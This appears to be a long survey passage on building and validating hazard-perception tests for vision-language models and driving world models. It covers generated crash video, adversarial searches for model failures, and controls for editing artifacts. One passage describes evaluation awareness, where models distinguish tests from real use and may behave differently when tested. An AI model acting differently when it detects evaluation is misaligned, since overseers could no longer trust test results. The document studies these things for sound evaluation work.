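The researchers took 100 dashcam videos of accidents involving the car carrying the camera and had world models continue each one from about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. The models received one frame and the path the car actually drove, but not how other road users would move. People then labelled each generated clip as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had made it.

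When started half a second before impact, Vista and GEM, two published driving world models, generated the collision in 9% and 12% of cases, and the rates were lower when they started earlier. The researchers' own model, which they call neutral, reached 86%. They trained it on nuScenes and accident videos, and crash clips made up 41% of the training samples after balancing. The training also gave extra weight to the image areas occupied by other road users, because these are often small.

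When Vista and GEM avoided the crash, they did so in four ways:

- The camera car left its prescribed path, for example by slowing down or stopping. This was the most common way for both models.
- The other vehicle moved at the same speed as the camera car, or the scene froze, so the gap never closed.
- The other road user braked, accelerated or turned away.
- The other road user faded from the picture.

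The first two accounted for nearly two thirds of the scenes. In one example, a van crossed in front of the car and the real drive ended in a side collision. Vista made the van vanish, while GEM stopped the camera car.

A model trained on crashes could generate crashes everywhere, so the researchers also tested all three models on clips without a collision. On 50 clips from the same accident collection, the neutral model generated a false collision in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 ordinary clips from nuScenes, none exceeded 1%.

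The 8% corresponds to only four clips, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. The safe clips also came from windows that didn't include the accident, often when the vehicles were probably still farther apart. They show that the neutral model doesn't generate a crash whenever footage looks like an accident video. Real near misses, in which two vehicles come just as close as in the accidents but don't collide, would be a harder test.

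### Prescribed motion and a pedestrian dummy

A builder who wants a particular hazard can specify how the other road user moves in the world model's video. For 158 scenes from nuScenes, the researchers used STRIVE, a program that searches for dangerous movements, to move a vehicle or pedestrian into the camera car's path. They converted the movement into boxes in each frame and compared the boxes with the neutral model's output.

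The generated vehicles moved sideways about 96% as far as instructed, and the pedestrians 84% as far. A pedestrian who falls short by that much may end up at the kerb instead of in the lane, which would change the right answer from "brake" to "watch". The experiment tested whether the model follows instructions, so it isn't evidence that the model would predict such a movement without being instructed to.

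The researchers also tested whether more faithful video leads to better driving decisions. In 200 scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, two planners each proposed a path, one good and one bad. A world model generated a video for each path, and a formula scored the videos for safety, progress and comfort. Always choosing the better path would give an average benchmark score of 0.959, and choosing at random between 0.48 and 0.58. Choosing by the formula's scores averaged 0.637 with Vista's videos and 0.783 with the neutral model's.

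In the six Wisconsin trials, researchers pulled a pedestrian dummy on a cart across the path of a research van. Some trials had snow on the ground, and in some the dummy emerged from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers took five frames before the crossing and five during it. At each frame, the world model had to help choose between driving on and braking, and the human driver's action counted as the correct answer.

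| Stage | Vista | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the dummy crosses (30 frames) | 100% | 90% |
| While it crosses (30 frames) | 30% | 100% |

Vista often kept the dummy at a constant distance even though the van was supposed to be approaching it, so it looked safe to keep driving. The neutral model made three mistakes, all by braking too early in the last frame before the crossing. The result fits the accident study, but it comes from only six crossings, at about 7 to 14 km/h.

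### Checking each generated clip

A generator trained on safe driving can remove the hazard that a builder asked for. Suppose a builder uses Vista to continue 100 scenes like those in the study, starting half a second before the impact, and bases the answer keys on the real outcomes. About 91 of the clips would show no collision. If the question is "Do the vehicles collide?", a VLM that correctly answers "no" for those 91 clips would be marked wrong on all of them, while one that always answers "yes" would get full marks. If the builder used the neutral model instead, about 14 of the 100 keys would still be wrong.

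The problem remains even when the clips are cut before the impact, as a test of warnings requires, because the generator may already have slowed the camera car or removed the van. The scene is then safe, but the answer key still calls for braking.

Ordinary measures of video quality don't reliably detect this, because they measure how closely a set of generated clips resembles a set of real ones. A sharp, smooth video in which the van stops in time can score well. Zeng and Dong also warn that better-looking video doesn't necessarily lead to safer driving.

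Somebody has to watch every clip, ideally without knowing what the builder asked for. At ten seconds each, 1,000 clips take less than three hours. The reviewer should check that the hazard stays in the picture, that the distance to it shrinks as it should, and that the camera car follows its path. Software can help find objects that vanish, but a detector alone wouldn't flag a van that keeps pace with the camera car when it should be getting closer, because the van stays detectable in every frame.

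If the other driver brakes convincingly, a failed clip may still work as a near miss with a new answer key, but a clip in which the van dissolves can't be used in the test. As with rejected edits, the builder should record which requests fail.

### Control, cost and gains from training

Newer systems give builders more control over what an object looks like. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lets the user describe each object in words or with a picture, as well as place its box. A VLM judged that objects matched the picture in 62.7% of cases and the words in 59.1%, compared with 13.4% and 11.6% for an earlier system. About four in ten objects still didn't match, so the builder of a test about an open pill case or an overloaded truck would have to check every one.

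Generating the video takes more machine time than checking it. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds on one graphics processor to generate a 25-frame clip, so 1,000 clips take about 6.4 hours. M4World generates 2.3 frames per second for six cameras and a LiDAR scanner, using eight A100 processors. *HelloWorld* cuts the number of generation steps from 20 to four to save time. It also distinguishes video that responds to a driver's actions from a validated simulation, which needs correct vehicle dynamics and reactive traffic as well.

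Several of these systems improve driving models when their video is used as training data. Cheng and colleagues added 500 generated clips of trucks carrying trees to 50,000 real clips, and the share of such trucks that a detector found rose from 1.0% to 69.7%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, started with a driving model that crashed in 58.8% of rare situations in a simulator. Further training on ordinary drives lowered the rate to 11.1%, and adding generated video of rare events lowered it to zero. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ordinary drives. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only about 18 scenes, in which case the drop from 11.1% to zero would be a difference of two scenes.

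Training gains like these don't show that generated video makes a valid test. A detector can learn what a tree truck looks like even if fifty of the 500 clips show the wrong truck, but in a test set those fifty clips would have wrong answers. A test is also valid only if models fail on the generated scenes for the same reasons as on real ones, which training gains don't establish.

Liu and colleagues, however, use generation in a way that would suit a test set. They keep the real front-camera video and generate only the side and rear views. If the hazard is in front of the car, the footage of it remains real, and the builder can write the answer key from the recording.

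## Searching for scenes on which a model fails

A simulator can produce thousands of scenes with a pallet just past a crest, and a good model may get nearly all of them right. An adversarial search uses the model's answers to choose which scenes to try next, so a larger share of the tested scenes cause errors. This finds failures faster than random sampling, but it makes the resulting score harder to interpret.

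### How the loop works

For the pallet item, a search could go like this:

1. Sample 50 scenes with the pallet 70 to 90 metres ahead and with varied weather, light and colours.
2. Ask the model about each scene five times and record the share of wrong answers.
3. Keep the ten scenes with the most wrong answers. Make 50 new scenes from them by changing one setting or by mixing the settings of two scenes.
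4. Replace any new scene that breaks a constraint, and return to step 2.

The score in step 2 has to be on a graded scale, because if the model gets all 50 scenes right, marking each answer "right" or "wrong" doesn't show which scene came closest to causing an error. With an open model, the builder can use the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer instead.

Without constraints, the search could settle on a black pallet on an unlit road at midnight, which no driver would see either.

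Sorokin and Friedl ran this kind of search, called a genetic algorithm, on their rendered car interiors. They score each scene by the weighted share of features the model gets right, with a seat belt or a child seat counting twice as much as the driver's expression. A second score rewards scenes that differ from those already tried. Counting any score below 90% as a failure, GPT-5-Chat failed on 18.7% of random scenes and 46.5% of scenes from the search, while Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 4.2% and 29.7%.

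The researchers also grouped similar failures into clusters. When the models answered fixed questions, random sampling found failures in almost as many clusters as the search did, so the search mostly found more failures of the same kinds. When the models wrote free captions, the search found failures in 86% of the clusters for Gemini, while random sampling found them in only 24%.

### Searching over movements

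This kind of search is older than VLMs. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. A learning algorithm controls whatever the system cannot, such as the wind or the other aircraft. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm's reward depends on whether a failure occurs and on how likely the chosen disturbances are.

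Likelihood matters because almost any vehicle will crash if its surroundings are hostile enough. An oncoming driver could swerve into its lane at the last moment, for example, and no software could prevent the collision. Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most likely sequence of events that leads to a failure.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which looks for encounters that end badly with a new system but not with an older one. A builder updating a VLM could use the same idea to find hazards that the old version recognized and the new one misses.

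*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that it tended to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE. The method takes eight-second recordings of real traffic from nuScenes and changes the movements of the surrounding vehicles until one of them hits the car under test. A neural network trained on ordinary traffic penalises unlikely movements. The penalty is weaker for the vehicle about to collide, because the training data contains no collisions and the full penalty would discourage them.

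A simple rule-based planner crashed in 27.4% of the altered scenes, compared with 1.2% of the originals. Rempe and colleagues then ran a second search for a path that would have avoided each crash. They found one in 86.8% of cases and discarded the other scenes.

Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, change the behaviour of only one road user. They look for the one whose caution keeps the scene safe, such as a driver waiting at a side road. For crossing paths, their danger score is

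relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5).

A driver travelling at 10 metres a second scores 5 if they reach the crossing point 1.5 seconds after the car, and 2 if they reach it 4.5 seconds after. The program picks the road user with the highest score and steers it towards the crossing point while shrinking the time gap. The other road users react as a learned traffic model predicts.

Over 8 to 10 seconds, this caused collisions in 22.7% of cases, compared with 15.3% for STRIVE and 12.3% for CCDiff, another recent method. The movements also stayed closer to the recorded ones. Each method had 16 attempts at each of 100 scenes, and the researchers kept the most dangerous attempt for each scene. In a separate comparison, choosing the road user by danger score rather than at random made little difference to the collision rate (11.0% compared with 10.0%), but it made the movements much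 more realistic.

STRIVE and CounterScene work with the positions of vehicles, not with camera images. Rempe and colleagues state that STRIVE assumes perfect perception, so it can't reveal that a model has missed a van. To test a VLM, the builder would have to render the movements as video and ask about the pictures. The second search, which looks for a way to avoid the collision, is still worth copying. In a perception test, the equivalent is checking that a person can recognize the hazard in the same picture in time.

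### Searching over images and questions

*DASH*, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), searches for pictures in which a VLM reports an object that isn't there. A language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object, and an image generator turns them into pictures. The program then adjusts the generator's input to minimise

−log P(the VLM answers "yes") − log(1 − P(a detector finds the object)).

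The first term is small when the VLM reports the object, and the second is small when an independent object detector doesn't find it. Without the second term, the generator could make the first one small by drawing the object.

The generated pictures are used only as search queries. For each one, the program retrieves similar images from a collection of billions of web images and keeps those for which the VLM outputs "yes" and the detector finds nothing. It then searches for more images like these to check that the error is systematic. For 380 objects and three VLMs, Augustin and colleagues collected more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. One cluster contains pictures of beads in which a VLM wrongly detected a leopard. Searching with the written descriptions alone produced fewer clusters.

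Since the final images come from the web, a test built this way has no artifacts from the image generator. A search for "deer" would find scenes without deer that cause false alarms, which are good candidates for matched safe scenes. To find deer that the model overlooks, the builder would have to reverse both terms. The detector would then have to confirm that a deer is present, so the search would lose every deer that the detector also misses.

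A program can also keep the photographs fixed and search for difficult questions about them. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 photographs to train one VLM to ask questions that another VLM would answer incorrectly. A third model checked that each question was clear and judged the answers. The second VLM answered 32.2% of the valid questions incorrectly when the questioner was untrained, and 47.6% when it was trained.

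People can also search for failures. A builder might pay them to photograph their kitchens and show them the model's answer after each attempt. They know about dangers that no program lists, but Jain and colleagues argue that searching by hand is slow and that people overlook subtle details in favour of conspicuous objects. Paying for each failure also gives people a reason to submit ambiguous pictures, so someone else should confirm each failure before the builder pays.

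### Turning a model's errors into pictures

*DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) collects a model's wrong answers and edits the photographs so that those answers become correct. It was built at Alibaba to train models, and its questions cover general perception, such as counts, colours and positions, rather than hazards. The same procedure could produce hazard tests, and the paper gives unusually complete figures for each stage.

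The researchers started with 48,012 image-question pairs. They sampled many answers from the model Qwen3.5-9B at a setting that makes its answers more varied, and added other possible values of whatever the question asked about. This gave 487,812 candidate errors. For each image, they kept the candidates to which the model assigned the highest probability.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers kept | 114,982 |
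| Sent to image editing | 96,320 |
| Edited images produced | 91,986 |
| Passed the automatic checks | 43,169 |
| Approved by people | 28,960 |

In one example, the question is "What is the size of the red block?", the correct answer is "small" and the wrong answer is "large". The image editor, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, enlarges the block. A second VLM checks that the edit worked, looks plausible and changed little else. In the strict version of the check, the VLM also answers the question from the edited picture without being given the intended answer.

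People approved 28,960 of the 96,320 candidates sent to editing, or 30.07%. The approval rate ranged from 65% for descriptions of whole scenes to 8% for reading charts. It was 26% for counting questions, which still make up half of the approved edits because so many of the candidates were counting errors.

Twelve professional annotators each reviewed 500 pictures an hour, or about one every seven seconds. One person judged each picture, and a second check covered 10% of them. The annotators saw the intended answer and decided whether the picture supported it, which is easier than finding the answer unaided. They still rejected a third of the pictures that had passed the automatic checks.

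Cui and colleagues put each original image and all its edits in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a model could have trained on the enlarged block and then been tested on the same table. The test set has 3,078 originals and 1,922 edits. The results table gives the accuracy of four models on it, before and after training on the rest of the data.

| Model | Originals, before | Edits, before | Originals, after | Edits, after |
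|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.4% | 62.2% | 70.8% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.2% | 43.9% | 62.0% | 55.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40.9% | 37.4% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.9% | 52.7% | 62.4% | 56.5% |

Before training, all four models did worse on the edited pictures than on the originals, by 3 to 7 points. Qwen3.5-9B dropped only 4.3 points, even though it was the model whose errors the researchers collected. This is probably because the correct answer to an edited picture is one that Qwen3.5-9B already tended to give. A model that always answers "large", for example, gets the original wrong and the edit right. Accuracies that count each picture separately don't show this, so a hazard test built this way should give credit only when a model gets the original and all its edits right.

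On public benchmarks, the training helped Qwen3.5-9B most. Its score on MMVP, where a model must answer both questions in a pair correctly, rose from 63.3% to 74.7%, while the other three models gained between 0.7 and 3.3 points. Training on edits that didn't target its own errors raised Qwen3.5-9B's score only to 69.3%. The researchers conclude that models' errors overlap but are not interchangeable. On the researchers' own test set, the other models gained more than Qwen3.5-9B, perhaps because they started from lower scores and could learn more from questions of the same type.

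For hazards, the method would produce matched scenes. If a model answers "the road is clear" when there is a deer in the lane, the editor removes the deer and the answer becomes correct. If the model reports that a closed pill case is open, the editor opens the lid.

### Why a search doesn't give a failure rate

Builders may also want to know how often a model would fail in use. Suppose it fails on one scene in 10,000, so *p* = 0.0001. The relative standard error is the typical random error of an estimate as a share of the true value. For *n* random scenes it is

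√((1 − *p*) / (*n* × *p*)).

To bring this down to 10%, a tester needs about a million scenes, which contain about 100 failures.

Importance sampling needs fewer scenes because it draws failures more often and then gives each one less weight. If a scene has probability *P* in use and probability *Q* in the search, a failure on it counts as *P*/*Q* of a failure. Suppose the search makes every failing scene exactly 1,000 times as likely as in use, so that one scene in ten is a failure. Each failure then counts as 1/1,000, and the relative standard error is

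√(0.9 / (*n* × 0.1)),

which is 10% for *n* = 900. With 90 failures in 900 scenes, the estimate is 90/900 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000.

The saving depends on weights that are known and nearly equal. Suppose half of the failures in use involve pallets and half involve deer, but the search concentrates on pallets and produces 999 pallet failures and one deer failure in 10,000 scenes. A sample of 900 scenes has a 91% chance of containing no deer failure, in which case the estimate is about half the true rate. A single deer failure in the sample would have a weight of 0.5 and raise the estimate by more than five times the true rate. If the search can't produce deer at all, adding more scenes won't correct the error.

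Lee and colleagues list importance sampling among the ways to find rare failures faster in simulation, where a program can calculate each scene's probability. The resulting failure rate applies only to traffic as the program models it. A genetic algorithm changes its proposals after every round, so its scenes don't have simple importance weights.

A failure rate found by searching photographs can't be converted into a failure rate in use, because nobody can calculate how likely a camera in use is to record a particular image of a kitchen, or how likely an image editor is to produce it.

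### What selecting on failure does to a test set

Selecting scenes on which one model fails also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 candidate scenes, including 300 on which both fail. If the builder keeps only the 1,000 scenes on which A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 70%, although both are 90% accurate on the full set.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found, across 18 pretrained language models, that using one model to filter the test items disproportionately lowered the scores of that model and others derived from it. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filtering model, especially when that model was strong.

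Some failures are shared across models, however. The images that Augustin and colleagues found with three VLMs also misled seven others. Jain and colleagues trained a separate questioner for each of three Qwen models. Questions about traffic signs stayed hard for all three models, with failure rates of 60%, 49% and 41% from the smallest to the largest. On questions about small differences between similar things, the failure rate fell from 58% to 12%, so a test set full of them would have been fairly easy for the largest model.

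A search also tends to repeat whatever has already made the model fail. When Jain and colleagues left out the rewards for variety, the failure rate rose from 47.6% to 66.7%, but the questions became repetitive, often just "How many...?", and covered 108 skills instead of 126. A hazard test set built this way could contain 400 versions of the same scene, such as a pallet in the rain.

Label errors accumulate among the failures as well. Suppose 20 of 1,000 yes/no items have the wrong answer key, and a model answers 95% of all the questions correctly. It appears to fail on

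980 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.95 = 49 + 19 = 68 items,

so label errors make up 2% of the set but 28% of the apparent failures. For a model that is right 99% of the time, they make up about two thirds.

*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) measured how often apparent failures were real in a search that alters both images and questions. A judging model confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In 14.8% of cases, the change had altered the correct answer, so the VLM may have been right. Most of the rest were invalid or undecided, and in 1.4% of cases the VLM's answer was correct but missing from the key. The judge confirmed failures most often when only the image had changed, at 86% to 92%. People agreed with 89% to 95% of the failures the judge confirmed.

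The problem also affects simulated scenes. In Sorokin and Friedl's search, 43% of GPT-5-Chat's failures were on the rendered smiles with the doubtful answer key.

### Making the set usable

Searching against several models spreads the disadvantage among them. In the example with A and B, keeping every scene on which either model failed gives 1,700 scenes, and both models score 41%. A third model, C, that is equally good but was not used in the search still has an advantage. If C shares 300 failures with each of the others, it scores at least 65%. Builders should therefore use some models only for searching and compare only models that were not used in the search, preferably from other families. Models that check the labels should also be separate, because a picture that the checker misreads may be left out of the test.

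To keep the scenes varied, a limit for each kind of hazard is more reliable than a general measure of difference between images, which can give a high score to 500 scenes of pallets that differ only in colour and weather. The builder can define each kind using the six dimensions from the hazard list and accept, for example, no more than 20 scenes with the same object, position and visibility.

People should then relabel the failures together with a similar number of scenes that the model got right, without knowing which are which. If they relabel only the failures, the searched model's score can only go up, and wrong answer keys that match its answers stay in the set. Duan and colleagues' annotators decided on the correct answer before they saw the model's. Because commercial models' answers can vary, the researchers also repeated each test of those models five times and counted a failure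 only if at least three of the new answers were wrong. This removes scenes that a model failed only by chance.

Finally, the builder needs a random comparison sample from the same program or source images, drawn without any search and labeled by people in the same way. If a model that was not used in the search scores 60% on the searched scenes and 95% on the random ones, the searched scenes are hard for other models too. If it scores 95% on both, the searched scenes are mostly hard for the models used in the search. The builder should also use the random scenes to judge which of two models is better overall, because no model's errors influenced their selection.

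## Checking that synthetic artifacts do not drive the score

Comparing the searched scenes with a random sample shows whether the search made them harder. But both sets come from the same simulator or editor and contain the same artifacts, so the builder needs separate checks to find out whether models respond to the hazard or to the artifacts.

### Three ways an artifact can change an answer

An artifact can make the hazard harder to recognize. If the editor draws a deer with a smeared head, a model that would recognize a real deer may miss it, and the score on hazardous scenes will be too low. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (2024) found that the VLMs of the time hallucinated more on synthetic images than on natural ones with similar content. The models also answered "no" more often on synthetic images, which would lead to fewer warnings if they were asked whether there is a hazard.

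A model's wrong answers don't always reveal that artifacts caused them. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) sort answers to counterfactual images into correct, prior-following and other. If a drawing is too poor for a model to count the legs, some of its wrong answers should fall into "other". But a model that can't make out a deer on the road will probably report a clear road, which is also the prior-following answer.

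If an artifact appears only in the hazardous pictures, a model can use it to identify them without recognizing the hazard, and its score will be too high. In SafetyPairs, only the safe pictures are edited, so a model that flags anything odd as hazardous would score too low.

Test sets that mix sources carry this risk too. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for fixed cameras and similar uses, takes about 20% of the items in some parts from a simulator to cover collisions and industrial accidents. If most of the simulated clips show accidents and most of the real ones don't, a model can guess the answer from the style. In TSHA, Yu and colleagues used generated images for severe hazards such as open flames, and took many of the ordinary rooms from existing photo collections. Their two auditors judged 98.5% and 99% of a sample of the generated images physically plausible, but images that look plausible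 to people can still contain traces that a model picks up.

Finally, an artificial-looking picture may indicate to the model that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish a test from real use. If a model warns more readily in tests than in use, its score on hazardous scenes will be too high and its score on safe scenes too low.

The evidence for this effect comes from text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists artificial-looking inputs, such as mock websites, among the cues that models mention. *EvalDetectBench* cites experiments by Anthropic in which changing the internal signals linked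 to evaluation awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour. A rendered street might be a similar cue, but these studies don't show that VLMs answer more cautiously when a picture looks artificial.

A builder can check whether recognizing a test changes a model's answers by showing it the same pictures twice, once with a sentence saying they come from a live camera and once with one saying they come from a test. More false alarms in the second run would be a warning sign. No difference would be weak evidence that there is no effect, since the model may ignore the sentence.

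The effects of synthetic artifacts can cancel out in the score. Suppose a model would recognize 60 of 100 real deer. In the edited pictures, bad drawing makes it miss 10 of those 60, but sharp outlines help it recognize 10 of the other 40. The score is still 60%, although the artifacts changed 20 of the 100 answers.

### When the generator leaves the hazard out

Before looking for synthetic artifacts, the builder has to make sure the picture contains the hazard. Image generators learn from ordinary pictures too, so they share some of the priors the test is meant to expose.

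In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave 14 image generators matching prompts. One version followed the laws of nature, while another changed a law and described what the picture should then show. All 14 generators did worse on the changed version. When a Qwen model scored the images, Google's Nano Banana Pro fell from 0.95 to 0.67 out of 1, and Qwen-Image fell from 0.83 to 0.35.

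A second experiment, with unusual combinations of objects, is more relevant to scenes such as a deer on a road, which break no law of nature. Ten open generators scored 0.92 to 0.99 on common combinations and 0.80 to 0.90 on rare ones. Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of objects or properties in the changed-law prompts with descriptions, which raised all ten scores by only 0.01 to 0.09. A builder whose generator keeps drawing closed pill cases could therefore try the prompt "a shallow plastic tray with seven compartments, all the lids up".

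Spelling out the relations between objects may help more. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models*, 35% of the images made from captions matched the intended scenario, compared with 85% when the prompt included a scene graph, though the comparison covered only 20 scenarios. *EMBGuard* describes a check that pairs each relation with a question, such as "Is the outlet beneath the plant pot?", and keeps an image only if it shows every relation.

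Outright refusals seem less common. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators on requests for images that could serve a harmful purpose. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused most often, turning down 5.38% of requests. Rates for hazardous scenes may differ, especially for scenes with children. Refusals are also easier to count than altered scenes, because a generator that closes the pill case, or avoids the crash as some world models do, still produces a normal-looking file.

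An automatic checker may share the generator's priors and approve the closed case, so people should label the pictures without knowing the request, as with generated video. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label each image of a real kind of object this way, and kept the image only if both chose the intended answer.

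### Running the editor without changing anything

The first control is a no-op edit. The builder gives the editor the original photograph and tells it to change nothing, then compares the model's answers on the original and the output. Any consistent difference comes from the editor's processing, because the content should be the same.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) reports this control for 500 photographs. The main experiment removed an object from each picture with Qwen-Image-Edit and measured how much this changed the answers of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to decide whether each picture supported a given statement, contradicted it, or did neither.

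The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. If *p* is an answer's probability before the edit and *q* its probability afterwards, the shift is

½ × the sum of |*p* − *q*| over all the answers.

For example, if the three probabilities change from 80%, 15% and 5% to 70%, 20% and 10%, the shift is ½ × (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10. A shift of 0 means the probabilities did not change, and a shift of 1 means all the probability moved to answers that had none before.

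| When the model answered | Edit | Mean shift | Top answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | No-op | 0.0348 | 3.6% |
| Before explaining | Object removed | 0.0960 | 9.4% |
| After reasoning step by step | No-op | 0.0787 | 8.0% |
| After reasoning step by step | Object removed | 0.1381 | 13.8% |

Removing an object shifted the model's answers more than the no-op edit did. The difference was 0.0612 (95% interval 0.0424 to 0.0807) when the model answered before explaining, and 0.0595 (0.0277 to 0.0919) when it reasoned first. Traces of the editor's processing therefore can't explain the whole effect.

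Synthetic artifacts may still explain a good part of the removal shift. The no-op shift was 36% as large as the removal shift when the model answered first, and 57% as large when it reasoned first. Some of the no-op shift may also be ordinary variation in the model's reasoning. Running the model twice on the untouched photograph would show how much.

The comparison also leaves out the artifacts that matter most in a hazard test, which come from filling a hole or blending a deer into a road. A no-op edit does neither, so it can look cleaner than a real one. The pipeline also selected objects without using the question, so some removals may have been irrelevant to the answer. The result covers one model and one editor, so builders need to repeat the control with their own.

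In a hazard test, the no-op copy can also replace the original photograph as the matched safe scene, so that both pictures have been through the editor. Wang and colleagues similarly used Gemini to generate or regenerate both their ordinary and their counterfactual images. On questions about which way an object faces, Qwen3-VL 32B still scored 47.4 points lower on the counterfactual images, a gap that a difference between photographs and generated images can't explain.

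They also checked whether such images are too odd for a model to read. When they showed a larger Qwen3-VL model 16 solved examples before each question, its accuracy rose by 27.2 points on the counterfactual images and by only 2.9 on the ordinary ones. The model could evidently read many of the pictures it had got wrong. A builder can run the same test on hazardous scenes that a model misses, as long as the examples include safe scenes and come from other source images.

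### Measuring where the picture changed

The next check is whether the edit changed anything outside the masked area. HazardForge's checking model compares only that area, so it can't detect that a parked car has vanished from the other side of the road.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, edited the feature that a model had given as the reason for its answer, then asked the question again. They suggested using masks and a measure of image similarity to control the edits. The expanded version, *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026), has a full procedure:

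1. A language model reads the edit instruction and identifies the object.
2. A detector finds the object, and a segmentation model traces its outline. They use the edited picture if the object is new, and the original if the edit removes or changes it.
3. The software widens the outline slightly to make a mask and aligns the two pictures, because editors sometimes shift the whole image by a few pixels.
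4. It marks a pixel as changed if its colour, edges or surrounding structure differ by more than a set amount.
5. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the mask have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside.

Each failed edit gets one more attempt, and about a fifth pass the second time. On 128 edits, the automatic decision matched one annotator's in 89.8% of cases and another's in 95.3%, while the two annotators agreed with each other in 86.7%.

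The 30% limit is too loose for small hazards. In a 1920 × 1080 image, a deer that fills 1% of the frame covers 20,736 pixels. An edit could change about 616,000 pixels outside the deer, or 30 times its area, and still pass. The pipeline in *Counterfactual Tests* has a better rule for small objects, which requires at least half of the changed pixels to lie on the object named in the instruction. For the deer, that allows at most 20,736 changed pixels elsewhere.

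An added deer should cast a shadow on the road, so allowing no change outside the mask would be too strict. The builder can extend the mask to cover the shadow and use no-op edits to measure how many pixels the editor normally changes by accident. Checking where pixels changed can't show whether the deer itself looks odd, because any artifact on the deer lies inside the mask.

### Inserting something harmless

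To test whether models react to inserted objects in general, the builder has the same editor add a harmless object of about the same size in the same place. On a kitchen table, this could be a closed pill case instead of an open one. Harmless objects are harder to find for a road scene, because most objects in a lane are a reason to brake, but a manhole cover or a patch of new tarmac would work.

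Suppose a model warns about 5% of the untouched photographs, 6% of the no-op edits, 25% of the harmless insertions and 80% of the hazards. The jump from 6% to 25% shows that inserting something is enough to cause many alarms. If inserted objects set off the same share of alarms in the hazardous pictures, independently of whether the model recognizes the danger, the share of hazards it recognizes is roughly

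(0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 73%.

The correction is only approximate because the model may be reacting to the object rather than to how the editor drew it. A manhole cover can look like a hole, and a closed pill case near a child might worry a careful person too. A few real photographs of the same harmless objects help separate the two explanations. If the model also raises alarms on those, it is reacting to the objects rather than to the editing.

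### Looking for traces with a classifier

The builder can use a small classifier to check whether the hazardous and safe pictures differ in ways unrelated to the hazard. The classifier has to work without recognizing the deer, so it sees only small patches, and the builder first subtracts a blurred copy of each patch to leave mostly noise and fine texture. If the editor redraws the whole picture, the patches can come from the background. If the editor changes only the area inside a mask, the patches should come from the edge of the mask in both the hazardous and the safe picture.

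As in DreamRealm, everything from one source image has to stay in the same part, either training or test.

A classifier that guesses will usually score between 43% and 57% on 100 test pairs, with one patch taken from each picture. A score of 80% would mean that the software has left a pattern that differs between the hazardous and the safe pictures. Common causes, such as saving the originals as JPEG files and the edits as PNG files, are easy to fix. The builder can resize and compress all the pictures the same way, then train the classifier again.

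Imitating a camera also helps with rendered scenes. Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026), in *RealityBench*, rendered scenes of solar installation and car repair with a simulated phone camera. They focused 15% of the frames on the wrong place and added hand-shake blur to another 15%. They also added sensor noise and other lens and colour effects, and compressed every frame as a JPEG.

A classifier's success doesn't prove that a VLM uses the same traces. Like the extra leg in Vo and colleagues' test, the traces may show up in the image encoder's output without affecting the answer. To find out, the builder can split the hazardous pictures into two halves by how confidently the classifier identifies them. If the VLM does much better on the half with the clearest traces, and the hazards are equally visible in both halves, the traces are probably raising its score.

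### Repeating the edits with a second editor

Different editors leave different traces, so the builder should remake part of the set, perhaps 100 pairs, with an editor from another company. If the scores change a lot, the editor is affecting the result.

Ding and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash this way. Their score is the share of edits after which both the model's answer and its explanation fitted the new picture. With the same Qwen model as judge, it was 0.61 for pictures from Google's editor and 0.60 for pictures from FLUX.2 Max. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the scores were 0.53 and 0.54. Replacing the judge clearly changed the score more than replacing the editor, but the judge also chose which features to edit, so the change may not be due to marking alone. The intervals extend about five points on either side of each score, so the editors could still differ modestly.

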